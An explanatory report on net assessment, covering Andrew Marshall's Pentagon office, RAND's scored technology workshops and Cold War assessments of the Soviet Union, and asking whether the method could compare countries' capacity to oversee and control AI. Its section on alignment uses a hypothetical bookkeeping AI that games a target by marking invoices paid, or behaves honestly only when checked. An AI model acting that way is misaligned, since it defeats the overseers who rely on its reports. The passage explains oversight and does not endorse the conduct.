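# Net assessment as a way to compare countries' capacity to build aligned AI

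## What are net assessment and national AI safety capacity?

Net assessment is a way of comparing competitors, most often two countries that might fight each other. The analyst compares each side's strengths and weaknesses with the other's, tracks how they change over time, and judges how much they would matter in a particular situation. Andrew Marshall, an American economist, developed the approach at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and then at the Pentagon, where he ran the Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. Analysts nearly always used the approach to study military questions. A newer, open question is whether it can also compare how well countries keep advanced AI safe.

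### What a net assessment is

"Net" is used roughly as it is in "net pay", to mean what remains after one thing is subtracted from another. A count of one side's bombers means little until someone compares them with the air defences they would have to cross. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), a directory of past and present senior Pentagon posts, describes the formal job of the director of net assessment, which was to assess the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military capabilities and military potential in comparison with those of other countries, to identify threats or opportunities. Including potential widens the job considerably, since a country with few warships today may have the shipyards to build many in ten years. The job description does not include recommending what the United States should do.

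People call net assessment diagnostic because it is meant to show where each side stands and why, without recommending a policy or giving a point forecast. Yang Zi of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore also calls Marshall's approach diagnostic in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (RSIS, 2025), and adds that it drew on history, economics and the study of cultures as well as military facts.

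Net assessment resembles several other kinds of analysis, and an invented case shows the differences. Suppose an island state fears a landing by a larger neighbour across a strait. An intelligence estimate would usually cover only the neighbour, including how many landing ships it has, how well the crews train and what its leaders seem to want, because intelligence agencies mostly study foreigners. A forecast would give the probability of an outcome, such as a one in ten chance of a landing by 2035. A war plan would set out where the island's missile crews should go on the first morning. An index would score both countries for naval strength, say 81 against 54, and rank them. A net assessment would examine how the landing ships would fare against the island's mines and missiles in that strait, and whether the military balance would shift over time towards the side buying ships or the side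 buying mines.

The island does badly on the index because an index is a like-for-like comparison, which compares how much of the same item each side has, such as ships. It may still do well in the strait, because a mine costs a tiny fraction of what the ship it sinks does. This is an asymmetry, a difference in aims, institutions, methods or costs that makes the same resource worth more to one side than to the other. Much of the work of a net assessment is looking for asymmetries and guarding against mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival shares one's own reasoning, values and ways of organising.

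The Pentagon's own office did not always stay within these limits. It championed a concept called Air-Sea Battle for a possible war with China, in which American bombers and submarines would knock out China's long-range radar before a larger naval assault. That is close to a war plan. Yang credits the office with forecasting conflicts 10 to 50 years ahead, and HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a summary of one of the office's budget lines, includes recommending strategies among the office's tasks. So the diagnostic rule describes the method better than it describes everything the office did. The rule is still worth keeping because an analyst who has already settled on a policy has a motive to find the balance that justifies it.

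### The Office of Net Assessment

Marshall joined RAND in 1949 and spent about two decades there, much of it studying the Soviet Union. In 1973 James Schlesinger, a former RAND colleague who had become secretary of defense, brought him to the Pentagon to run the Office of Net Assessment. Marshall held the post until January 2015, under eight presidents. James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, took over that May.

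The office was tiny. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025), a reprint of New York Times reporting, puts it at about a dozen civilians and officers and $10 million to $20 million a year, or at most about one dollar in every 42,000 of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, gives a similar headcount and a research budget of roughly $20 million. Much of the money went to outside researchers. Over the decades the office commissioned many studies and ran thousands of war games, often with the armed services or think tanks.

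The office's influence depended on who was secretary of defense. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s for ideas about fighting with speed, precision weapons and better surveillance, while other secretaries had less use for him. Much of the office's work was highly classified, and the political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, recalled that some assessments went to only one or two readers. Outsiders can therefore judge the office's record, including its well-known work on the Soviet Union, only from the part that has become public.

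On 13 March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, abolished the Office of Net Assessment. The trade publication Breaking Defense obtained the memo and described it in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. The memo moved the civilian staff to other jobs in the department, sent the officers back to their services and cancelled the office's contracts. It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office to fit Hegseth's priorities.

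The Pentagon said it closed the office so that resources could go to the most pressing security challenges. Five weeks earlier, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican and long-standing critic of the office, had written to Hegseth to ask for information about its net assessments since 2007 and its contracts over the past decade. He thought the office was wasteful and doubted that it was producing net assessments. Other critics complained that it had neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favor of distant wars that might never happen. Yang suspects that politics also played a part, and points to a Pentagon social media post from the day after the closure that tied the office to what it called the "Russian collusion hoax".

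Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, objected that the country was giving up an office built for long rivalries just as it had entered another one. He was not wholly detached, since Andrew Krepinevich, a former president of that think tank, had served in the office. Mahnken and Grassley could both be right, because they were partly addressing different questions. Mahnken was defending the need for net assessment, and Grassley was asking whether this office still supplied it.

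The closure did not last, at least formally. The administration's June 2025 budget request still included about $3.5 million for one of the office's research lines, according to HigherGov, more than Congress had provided for that line the year before. On 24 October 2025, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, with a smaller budget.

The office's standing in 2026 is less clear. The Office of the Secretary of War (the Pentagon has used "War" as a secondary title since September 2025) updated its directory in August 2026. The directory still lists the director of net assessment among the abolished posts, with Baker as the last name in the entry. This need not contradict the restoration, because the directory covers senior positions and a downgraded office could well exist without a director who advises the secretary in person. But the old office's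 main asset was its access to the secretary, and the directory gives no sign that the new one has it.

Net assessment can continue even if the office does not. Yang ends by urging think tanks elsewhere, in the East or West, to preserve the method and use it for their own purposes.

### Capability, alignment, oversight and control

Suppose a small building firm lets an AI system keep its books. The system's capability is what it can do, for instance whether it can match a year's bank statements to the receipts without a mistake.

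Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is not being watched. For example, a business owner might ask a system to reduce the number of unpaid invoices. The system could write to the customers who owe money, which is clearly what the owner meant, or it could mark the invoices as paid. Either would lower the number, and a more capable system would be better at both.

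Oversight is the ability of people and institutions to see and judge what AI systems and their developers are doing. The firm has some oversight if its accountant reviews the log of changes every month and understands the entries well enough to spot a false one. Control is the ability to limit, correct or stop a system, whether or not it is aligned. The owner has control if the system cannot pay out more than £500 without a signature and someone can cut off its access to the bank account halfway through a transfer.

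Oversight, control and alignment don't always occur together. If an accountant finds false entries but can't change the system's access, the firm has oversight without control. If the owner has an off switch but never reads the log, the firm has control, but the owner won't know when to use it. The £500 limit protects the firm even if the system is badly misaligned, though it is a nuisance when the system behaves well. Alignment is probably the hardest of the three to check from outside. If the books look honest whenever the accountant checks them, the system may be honest, or it may have learned when the accountant checks and be honest only then.

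There is no settled term for a country's ability to align, oversee and control the AI it builds or uses, as distinct from how capable that AI is. This report calls it "safety capacity". The definition includes AI that a country only uses because many countries build no frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time and the systems built on them. Such a country has little say in how a foreign company trains its models, but its hospitals and ministries may still depend on them, so somebody there has to be able to notice a fault and switch the system off. Safety capacity is also different from a record of few accidents. A year without accidents might reflect good engineering and alert inspectors, or it might reflect luck, much as a country at peace may or may not have an army that could defend it. The capacity need not be within the government. In some countries, most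 of the people who know how to test a frontier model probably work for the company that made it.

### Ahead in one, behind in the other

A country can have the best AI without being the best at keeping it safe. Suppose companies in one country build the world's strongest models, and its banks and power companies adopt them within weeks. The developers test their own models and send a summary to a small government office that lacks the legal power to halt anything. A second country's models are a year behind, but its inspectors examine each model before release, and every operator must show once a year that it can shut its AI systems down and carry on without them. If the same serious fault appears in both countries, an inspector in the second country finds it or, failing that, operators work manually for a few days. In the first country, the fault comes to light when customers complain, and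 the company decides what to do about it.

The two abilities can diverge like this because they depend on different resources. Capability comes from chips, data and engineers, and a company that improves it can sell the result. Oversight brings in no revenue, and it requires funded and staffed public posts, legal powers, and access to systems that their owners may prefer to keep private. A lead in capability can make the shortfall in oversight worse, because overseers have more to review when a system makes ten thousand changes a day than when it makes ten.

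A lead in AI capability may help a country with safety, because researchers can study the strongest models only if they have access to them, and the country can also use those models to check other systems. But a lead does not guarantee safety, so capability and safety are worth measuring separately.

In 2022 the Pentagon gave one of its offices the job of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The figure comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers military AI, not American companies or civilian regulators. It also measures staffing rather than results, and three good people with real authority might achieve more than ten without it.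 Still, the Pentagon fits the pattern of the first imaginary country, with ambitious plans but most of its overseers missing.

The figure of three out of ten describes only the United States, so a net assessor would want to know more before drawing any conclusion about the country as a competitor. They would ask who does this job in the Chinese armed forces and whether those people can stop a project, whether the gap is closing, and in what sort of emergency seven empty posts would make a difference.

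No one appears to have published a net assessment of countries' safety capacity. The nearest thing is the readiness index, which rates how prepared countries are to govern AI, using indicators that compilers usually score from public documents. It has the same limits as the naval index in the island example. Can the method Marshall built to compare American and Soviet power also compare how well countries align, oversee and control advanced AI? If so, where do the United States, China and Britain stand, based on evidence from 2025 and 2026?

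## How is a net assessment carried out?

The usual way to compare armed forces in the 1960s was to list each country's resources, such as soldiers, divisions, bombers and budgets. Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, called these lists an "evasion", because a list doesn't show what one country's forces could do to another's. He wrote the paper at RAND seven years before he took over the Office of Net Assessment, and it already contains much of the office's later approach.

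### What a list of forces leaves out

The Institute of Strategic Studies published one of the better lists every year. Marshall thought it very useful, but it left readers to judge the balance for themselves, and people tend to assume from such numbers that equal forces mean equal power. His counterexample was the German attack on France in 1940, when the two sides had about equal forces and equipment but the Germans routed the Allies. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, notes that the Allies had the larger forces overall and attributes the German victory to new ways of using their forces and equipment.

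A list also leaves out distance, and a division counts for little where nobody can supply it. Marshall described an attempt to account for this with a map of Asia, on which lines showed how far the United States and China could each support a given number of units using existing transport. The points where the two countries could support equal numbers lay well inside the continent, even in terrain as difficult as India's northern borders, contrary to what people usually said at the time.

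Planners fell into the same habit when they decided what to buy. If an opponent bought bombers, the Americans tended to buy more bombers, even where better air defences might have been more useful. If an opponent built a missile defence system, the Americans built one too. Marshall called this the "symmetry syndrome" and saw some reasons for it. Predicting how a war would go is difficult and uncertain, while matching an opponent's numbers is easy. Matching also leaves military leaders free to deal with everyday peacetime problems, such as keeping good officers and protecting the budget.

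Diplomats did it as well. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attacks, the Western countries wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, and the Soviet side wanted to monitor ground forces in central Europe. Each side spent its time trying to persuade the other. Marshall pointed out that they could have traded, with Soviet inspectors watching Western troops and Western inspectors watching Soviet missiles, so each side watched what it feared. The West never proposed this. He thought negotiators were so used to identical terms for both sides that they offered nothing else.

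### Why there is no league table

Ranking countries is harder when an analyst compares forces by what they could do to each other. If A would beat B, and B would beat C, A would not necessarily beat C, so "more powerful than" need not be a transitive relation. Marshall raised this only as a doubt, but *Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024), a RAND study of how to compare countries' military technology, treats it as a settled feature of the method.

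Suppose three countries each spend 100 on their navies. A buys submarines, B buys warships with long-range anti-aircraft missiles, and C buys patrol aircraft that hunt submarines. Each force can destroy twice its own value of the type it is good at fighting, while the victim can destroy only half its own value in return. A's submarines could then sink up to 200 worth of warships, so B would lose its whole fleet and A would lose 50 at most. By the same arithmetic, B's missiles would destroy all of C's aircraft, and C's aircraft would destroy all of A's submarines. The three countries can't be ranked, because each would decisively beat one rival and lose to the other. An index of naval spending would score all three at 100 and show them as equal.

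The numbers are invented, but the cause is real. A weapon mostly faces weapons of other kinds, and how well it does against one kind is a poor predictor of how well it does against another. Geography can have the same effect, since a navy that wins near its own coast may lose an ocean away.

Because a net assessment compares countries in pairs, the work grows quickly as countries are added. An index of ten countries needs only ten scores, but ten countries make 45 pairs, and if each pair is compared in three different situations, that is 135 comparisons. Grouping countries into alliances does not solve the problem. As Marshall observed, allies differ in training and in what they want from a war, so their forces cannot simply be added together.

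### Six principles

Schmid and colleagues draw six principles from the work of Marshall and his office. The first three are that military power depends on the scenario, that the countries are in competition, and that no country is a single, all-knowing, rational actor. The other three are that a net assessment uses many disciplines, is diagnostic, and follows the competition over time.

Marshall's point about lists implies that a net assessment depends on the scenario. The right comparison is usually between one side's technology and the other side's response to it, such as missiles against missile defences, or a cyberattack against the defender's security. Because the result depends on the scenario, somebody has to choose which scenarios to assess. A force may do very well in one and badly in another, and Marshall saw no way to combine the results except by weighing how likely each scenario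 was and how much it would matter. Those weights are partly a matter of opinion, so two analysts who agree on every fact could still disagree about the balance.

Schmid and colleagues use "competition" to mean that each country seeks something scarce, such as influence, against the other's resistance. A country's position is therefore always relative. Americans in 1966 liked to say that their forces were stronger than in 1960, but this meant little if other countries' forces had grown too. Identifying the competitor can be a large part of the work. *Net Assessment* (Bracken 2006), a guide for military officers by a Yale professor who had worked with the method for years, gives the example of General Motors. In the 1970s, the company watched Ford and Chrysler, which bought the same steel and hired from the same labour market. Toyota and Nissan, which ran their factories and inventories in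 a fundamentally different way, took market share from the American firms for 30 years.

Marshall's 1966 paper is most useful on the principle about rational actors. He complained that analysts explained a government's choices by its leaders' beliefs, when a large bureaucracy had made those choices. Lower-level officials generate only a few options, and the first one that looks satisfactory may be chosen, so the order in which they arrive can matter. Organisations also learn from the past, but they often give too much weight to one vivid episode and rule out things that would now work. Marshall had some evidence from a RAND planning game in which players designed forces for each side under realistic budget limits. The players designed forces that were too efficient and served a single clear policy, and they retired obsolete equipment far faster than any real military does. He also thought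 that a Soviet tank marshal's views on strategy were probably largely those of the tank forces.

Bracken makes the same point about the analysts' own side. Big organisations divide a problem among departments, and people tend to assume, often wrongly, that somebody puts the pieces back together. In most countries one department knows about the rival and another knows about the home forces, and each guards its information. Net assessment began as a way to bring that information together.

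Assessors draw on a discipline such as history or psychology only when it helps with the problem. The tools Bracken lists are simple: scenarios, war games, trends and considered judgment. In a basic war game, as Skypek describes it, a Red team plays the rival, a Blue team plays the home side, and a Control team referees. Assessors can use all these tools on problems that are too loosely defined for a mathematical model. Bracken distrusts big models because their builders often choose assumptions that make the modelling easier, and he has never found game theory very useful for net assessment. He recommends using simple models and thinking hard about what the results mean. His example is a two-hour analysis of British fighter losses over France in 1940, which he says led the government to withdraw its army instead of reinforcing it.

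Net assessments study change over long periods because yearly checks can miss slow changes. China's military capacity changed little from one year to the next, but Bracken looked across 20 years and found that the number of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan had gone from almost none to more than 800. Slow changes in one's own organisation are just as easy to miss, so he recommends asking where its current trends will lead if nobody acts.

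Bracken also lists six items, but his include asymmetries and the search for important questions that everyone else has neglected. Those two do not appear as principles in the RAND version. The lists overlap enough to describe one practice, but they are different people's summaries, not official standards.

### Three meanings of "diagnostic"

Writers on net assessment all seem to agree that it is diagnostic, but they use the word in different ways. It can mean that an assessment gives no policy advice, that it makes no point forecasts (predictions of one particular outcome, such as 300 ships by 2040), or that it looks for slow changes in a country's condition over decades. An assessment can have any one of these features without the others.

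Marshall's memo of August 1972, quoted at length in Watts's *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (2017), supports only the rule against advice. Marshall wrote that net assessment was "intended to be diagnostic". It would show where each side was efficient or inefficient and where the United States had a comparative advantage, but it would not recommend the size or structure of forces. An analyst could follow that rule and still recommend a treaty. Marshall broadened it in a memo of April 1973, quoted by Skypek, in which he wanted a diagnosis of problems and opportunities "rather than recommended actions". He set four questions for the analyst, which were whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting better or worse, and what its underlying causes are.

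Bracken mostly supports the rule against advice, saying that net assessment "rarely" recommends a strategy. He supports the horizon of decades much more strongly, counting it among the method's greatest contributions. He does not support a ban on forecasts. He thinks people are too pessimistic about forecasting and could get many things right if they thought about them at all. He heard the strategist Herman Kahn tell Pentagon officials that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on ending a nuclear war, because he had put two junior people on it for a couple of days and the whole Defense Department had done less.

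The case for avoiding point forecasts comes instead from Marshall's 1966 paper. Past decisions commit most of a military budget, so a country's forces in two years will look much like its forces today. After about four or five years, those commitments no longer determine what the forces will look like. A forecast then depends on understanding how the rival's bureaucracy makes decisions, and Marshall did not think anyone understood this well enough. But he hoped to reduce this ignorance, and he did not say that a good assessment should never contain a forecast.

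The founder of net assessment trusted forecasts for only five years ahead, so assessors usually use scenarios to look further. Skypek describes them extending long-term trends into several plausible futures, 20 to 25 years away, and asking how the balance would look in each. If one side does badly in all of them, that is useful to know even though nobody can say which will happen. The weakness is that the assessors may not have imagined the future that actually happens.

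A diagnosis can also serve as advice. Telling a defense secretary that a rival spends more on air defences than new bombers would cost the United States is strictly a diagnosis, but most secretaries would take it as a reason to buy the bombers.

### A format instead of a recipe

The six principles do not set out the steps of an assessment, and officials noticed this at the start. In 1972 Melvin Laird, then secretary of defense, objected to starting a national programme without a well-understood method. In *Program for National Net Assessment*, Kissinger (1973) then gave a group of officials until 15 May to define the process and discuss a suitable method. Three weeks earlier Marshall, who would chair the group, had told Kissinger that a committee of departments was unlikely to produce much of value, and that the exercise was best seen as a ploy to involve the main players before the real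 studies began.

In September 1973 the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) launched the first net assessment, a study of what it cost the United States and the Soviet Union to produce, maintain and operate comparable forces. The memorandum also called for trends and areas of comparative advantage, but the analysts had no set method and had to work out how to find them.

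Marshall kept it that way for four decades. Watts, who served in the office twice, recalls that Marshall compared an assessment to a doctoral dissertation, which has to contribute something new and which no formula can produce. Many of his staff found this frustrating. They did get a recommended format in late 1976. An assessment began with the basic state of the competition, in light of what each side was trying to achieve. It then covered long-term trends, the main asymmetries, and the main uncertainties, including gaps in the intelligence. It finished with two or three emerging problems or opportunities, identified early enough for the secretary to act on them.

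The format leaves open what to measure. Watts argues that no general rule can settle this, and that every choice of measure is partly subjective. He supports this with a series of historical cases, which also show that the easiest things to count may be poor guides to the outcome. During the Second World War, both contemporaries and later historians judged the German submarine campaign in the Atlantic mainly by the tonnage of Allied ships sunk. The tonnage was accurate and important, but it does little to explain why the Allies eventually won. In air combat, he finds that how well each pilot understands what is going on around him explains who wins better than any other factor, including the number of aircraft on each side. Nobody can put a figure on that understanding, and it is often hard to estimate in advance.

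Assessors also face more ordinary obstacles in getting evidence about their own side's weaknesses, which they need as much as evidence about the rival. Skypek reports that the Pentagon's own data were often imprecise or out of date, and that the armed services did not always want to show their weaknesses to a civilian office.

Because the method leaves so much to the analyst, a gifted one may see what a standard procedure would miss. But if the assessment rests on one person's judgment and is also secret, an outsider can neither repeat it nor find the step where it went wrong.

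### RAND's net technical assessment

The best documented public procedure is much more structured than anything Marshall set out. RAND designed it for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which wanted assessments of many technologies quickly enough to inform its annual budget. Schmid and colleagues call this procedure a net technical assessment. The name dates back to at least the 1970s, when, according to Skypek, an Office of Net Technical Assessment compared American and Soviet systems but did not address the larger strategic questions.

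An ordinary net assessment starts from what a country wants to achieve and can lead to any topic. RAND's process starts from a technology that both the United States and a rival already care about, because predicting progress in every technology at once would have added too much error. The Pentagon had 14 priority areas, including hypersonic weapons, biotechnology and quantum science. The organisers split each of the three broadest in two, which made 17. RAND and its partners ran the process for all 17 over about 18 months in 2021 and 2022.

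Each assessment began with a technical review. A team of specialists picked three to twelve technologies in the area that seemed feasible in less than 20 years and likely to matter militarily. They described how mature each technology was, how fast it was improving and what might delay it.

RAND then compared countries by counting patents and scientific papers. This is harder than it sounds, because the answer depends on the search terms. An expert started with a few hundred candidate keywords for each technology and kept only those that would not bring in irrelevant work. To find papers on quantum key distribution, for instance, the word "quantum" is useless, since most of what it finds is about something else. The search results produced four measures for each country:

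- papers among the most cited tenth in their year, as a measure of scientific output
- patents, adjusted for quality by a measure that tends to go with a patent's value
- the number of organisations publishing or patenting in the field
- how densely shared papers connect the country's researchers.

Schmid and colleagues give the example of quantum science, where China had 1,092 organisations publishing between 2016 and 2020 and the United States had 523. The ratio was larger for patenting organisations, at 201 to 59. This is still a like-for-like comparison, and they describe counting as probably necessary to a sound assessment but certainly not sufficient. Counting also misses anything that a government or company keeps secret.

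The "net" part of the assessment took place at the workshop, where military operators, strategists, regional experts and technical specialists met for a day and heard the results of the review. The organisers then presented three scenarios: ordinary peacetime rivalry between great powers, hostile activity against an American partner that stopped short of open war, and major combat. RAND chose them mainly to reflect American priorities rather than to suit the technology, so a technology could turn out to be of little use in any of them.

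For each scenario, participants proposed ways of using a technology to solve a military problem. They then scored every proposal from 0 to 5 on two scales.

| Score | Operational advantage | Time to develop and field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Never, because it is physically impossible |
| 1 | Relevant, but no direct effect | Unlikely within 20 years |
| 2 | Some convenient improvements | 10 to 20 years |
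| 3 | Some advantages for a mission | 5 to 10 years |
| 4 | Critical advantages | Near term, within the Pentagon's current multi-year budget plan |
| 5 | Changes how the American military operates | 1 to 2 years |

Schmid and colleagues plotted the average scores on a chart, with advantage on one axis and time on the other. Lines through each point showed the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the votes were spread. In one of their two sample charts, the scores cluster in the corner for large advantages that are available soon, while in the other they are scattered across the chart.

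The lines are needed because an average can hide disagreement. Suppose ten people score how long a technology will take. If all ten vote 3, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0. If five vote 1 and five vote 5, the average is still 3, but the standard deviation is 2. An average of 3 corresponds to 5 to 10 years, yet in the second case half the group expects the technology in a year or two and the other half doesn't expect it within 20.

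The organisers picked out the proposals with the widest disagreement and asked people to explain their votes, which sometimes showed that they had made different assumptions. Everyone then voted on those proposals again, to see whether the scores had moved closer together. This process comes from the Delphi method, an established way of combining expert opinions. RAND recorded persistent disagreement as a result in its own right. The day ended with a discussion of what the workshop had left out and how the rival might see things.

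Some weeks later, members of the intelligence agencies reviewed the draft in a two-hour video call. They could correct it with secret information, particularly about the rival's progress and any countermeasures it was planning. The review was meant to catch mirror-imaging and to avoid repeating an embarrassment of the 1950s, when RAND overrated Soviet bombers because the few people who knew about the bombers' faulty engines could not say so.

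### The one published finding

RAND's report describes the method but leaves out nearly all the results. The exception is a finding about quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys that lets users detect anyone who intercepts them. Schmid and colleagues could discuss this finding because other public sources had already reached the same conclusion.

China was the clear world leader. It had built a network linking satellites to the ground and another over fibre-optic cable. But when the workshop participants tried to use the technology in their three scenarios, they found that it gave neither side much advantage. It protects a signal from interception but not from degradation, and degraded signals were a major problem in many of the important missions. Friendly forces also had more practical ways to share keys.

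A ranking would have correctly recorded a win for China here, but it would have left out the reason not to worry much about it, which came from the workshop. The designers picked this one example themselves, so it can't show that the process usually works this well, but it does show what the extra step is for.

Two of the 17 areas, artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, came under the heading "trusted artificial intelligence and autonomy", and each had its own workshop. There is no good reason to read "trusted" as something close to "aligned". The heading came from the Pentagon's list of priorities, and Schmid and colleagues never define the word or describe any test of whether a system does what its users intend. Their method scores AI for military advantage and time to field, the same two scales it uses for lasers and hypersonic missiles. The participants may well have talked about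 reliability, and an unreliable system might have scored badly for advantage, but outsiders cannot tell because the findings of both workshops are unpublished.

### What the procedure cannot do

Starting from one technology makes the work manageable, but it prevents comparisons between technologies from different areas. Some participants in the hypersonics workshop wanted to discuss slower missiles, which can do many of the same jobs, but the process did not allow for this. A country could therefore learn how it compares with others in hypersonic weapons but not whether it needs them. Schmid and colleagues considered assessing several areas together but decided that participants could not absorb the technical background for all of them at once.

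The process also assumes that a country would rather lead in a technology than import it. That is usually reasonable for weapons, at least for a large country. It is less reasonable when a country can safely buy from an ally, and the process does not include a step for checking whether it can.

The scores are the opinions of informed people who have had to explain their reasoning. That makes them better than most opinions, but Schmid and colleagues say that a one-day workshop cannot give definitive findings. Voting again can bring participants closer to the truth, or only closer to the view of the most confident person in the room. Narrow lines on the chart show that the participants agreed, but people with similar careers may agree because they overlook the same things.

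Participants also scored everything from the American point of view. Each scenario included the rival's countermeasures and strategy, and the closing discussion and intelligence review added more about how the rival might think. But no Chinese or Russian planner scored the same proposals for usefulness to China or Russia. Schmid and colleagues note that another country could run the process from its own side. Two such assessments of the same technology might differ a good deal without either being wrong.

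The findings also go out of date, because they depend on the state of the technology and of world politics at the time of the workshop. The designers recommend checking the inputs periodically and reassessing when they have changed, but the process they ran did not include this step. This is a serious gap for AI, because an assessment from 2022 describes systems that hardly anyone still uses.

Finally, both scales measure what a technology can do for the military that has it and how soon. Neither has a separate score for whether the people in charge could notice a system going wrong, or stop it. Applying the process to AI safety would therefore require changing what is compared, as well as running another workshop.

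## What did net assessment get right about the Soviet Union?

Net assessment depends heavily on the analyst's judgment, so a good record would be the best reason to trust it. Admirers usually credit it with three successes against the Soviet Union. First, Marshall and a colleague explained why the Soviets built forces that other American analysts had not expected. Second, Marshall argued that military spending was a heavier burden on the Soviet economy than the CIA thought. Third, his ideas encouraged the Pentagon to push the Soviets into expensive defences. The evidence is strongest for the second success and weakest for the third. Some of this work predates the Office of Net Assessment, but it shaped how the office worked.

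### Why the Soviets built so many air defences

In the early 1950s, many American analysts predicted Soviet behaviour by asking what a sensible planner in Moscow would do. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015), a biography of Marshall up to 1973, describes how three social scientists at RAND tried to work out where the Soviets would put their long-range bombers. They considered distances, supply lines, weather and terrain, and chose western Siberia, along the Trans-Siberian Railway. Marshall and Joseph Loftus, an economist who had directed an Air Force targeting office, asked them why March Air Force Base, 80 miles from RAND, was where it was. The United States had chosen its base sites in the 1920s, when aircraft had a short range and their main job was to defend the borders. Soviet bases might have a similar history, but most of the analysts were not persuaded.

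Other RAND analysts relied on Soviet military writings, which played down nuclear weapons and stressed aircraft that support ground troops. Loftus and Marshall looked instead at what the Soviets were building. According to Schutte, nearly half the concrete poured in the Soviet Union in the late 1940s went into nuclear and missile programmes, although building materials were scarce. After the war the Soviets built no new aircraft designed for ground support and spent the money on bombers, interceptors and air defence.

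In 1956 the two men started Project Sovoy, which used secret intelligence to forecast Soviet forces. They treated the Soviet military as a group of large organisations, each with its own habits and a budget to protect. In July 1963 they reported that Soviet forces had "evolved as the result of decisions taken within a bureaucratic structure". Marshall later added that secrecy probably made this worse in Moscow than in Western capitals, and that branches of the Soviet military were fairly good at keeping their share of the budget.

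*Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024), a study of James Schlesinger's nuclear strategy, describes how this explained two puzzles. The Soviets spent heavily on air defence partly because they had a separate air defence service with high standing, and partly because their leaders remembered German air raids on Moscow. They also built many missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States, because the Ground Forces, which controlled the missiles at first, had little interest in striking another continent. Americans feared a nuclear Pearl Harbor and imagined that they had fallen behind in bombers and then in missiles. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) explains that the Soviets were more worried about a rearmed Germany.

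Later evidence mostly supports Loftus and Marshall. Balzer reports that from 1945 to the early 1960s the Soviets put more resources into air defence than into strategic offensive forces. In the 1960s, the Soviets spent 15% of their military budget on air defence, while the United States was cutting its own air defences. Vitalii Kataev, a senior official interviewed in 1993, attributed the later missile build-up to "a kind of internal arms race" within the Soviet defence industry.

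But a rational planner with the right facts might have made many of the same choices. Through most of the 1950s bombers were the main American threat, so air defence made sense. Shorter-range missiles were easier to build, as Schlesinger himself pointed out, and the first Soviet intercontinental missile worked so badly that the programme had to stop early. The organisational explanation, that a service was protecting its budget, better explains why Soviet spending on air defence stayed high after intercontinental missiles, which those defences could not stop, had become the greater threat.

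The same explanation fits the late 1960s less well. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched ones. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said in 1965 that the Soviets had given up trying to match American numbers. By 1975 the Soviets had 1,572 and 815. McNamara was badly wrong, but nobody relying on a theory of sluggish bureaucracies would have expected such a rapid build-up either. Balzer's explanation is that Soviet leaders changed their minds after the Cuban missile crisis, which sounds more like a decision from the top than bureaucratic habit.

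It is also hard to tell how much of this success came from the method and how much from secret information. Unlike most of their colleagues, Marshall and Loftus could read intercepted communications and, later, reports based on photographs from spy planes. In 1960, after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 and exposed the flights, the former RAND analyst Alain Enthoven told Marshall, "Now I understand what you and Loftus were talking about." Marshall had done less well without the secrets. In 1954 he and two colleagues predicted that the Soviets would keep an almost absolute advantage in intelligence for a decade, barring some spectacular new device. The U-2 began flying over the Soviet Union two years later.

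### How heavy was the Soviet defence burden?

In September 1975 Marshall sent his views on Soviet military spending to the staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. In the letter and memo, later released by the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975), he distinguished between the size and the burden of the Soviet military effort, which people often confused. Size meant how large the effort was compared with the American one, and burden meant how much the Soviet Union had to give up to pay for it.

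The CIA answered both questions from the same list of physical things, such as soldiers, tanks and aircraft. It estimated their total cost in dollars to measure size, and their total cost in roubles as a share of Soviet national output to measure burden. It often had no reliable rouble price, so it converted the dollar cost using a ratio that reflected how efficiently each country made that kind of item.

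These ratios mattered a great deal. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), prepared for the agency's director, put Soviet investment in interceptor aircraft at 300 million roubles, or $720 million, which makes each rouble worth $2.40. It put investment in Moscow's missile defences at 100 million roubles, or $165 million, which makes each rouble worth only $1.65. If the dollar figure for the interceptors was right but Soviet aircraft factories were half as efficient as the CIA assumed, each rouble would be worth $1.20, and the same interceptors would cost the Soviets 600 million roubles, twice the CIA's estimate.

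The CIA also revised its estimates of total Soviet defence spending sharply upwards in 1976. In 1967 it had expected Soviet military, nuclear and space spending to be at least 21 to 23 billion roubles in 1968. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, written after the revision, put defence spending in 1967 at 35 to 40 billion roubles. The two figures use different definitions and perhaps different prices, so the gap between them only roughly indicates the size of the revision.

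The revision also changed the trend in the military's share of Soviet output. According to *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, an article from the time, the agency's old figures showed that share falling from about 12% in the mid-1950s to about 6% in the mid-1970s, which implied that the Soviets were building a stronger military at less and less sacrifice. The new figures showed that the share had barely changed between 1967 and 1977.

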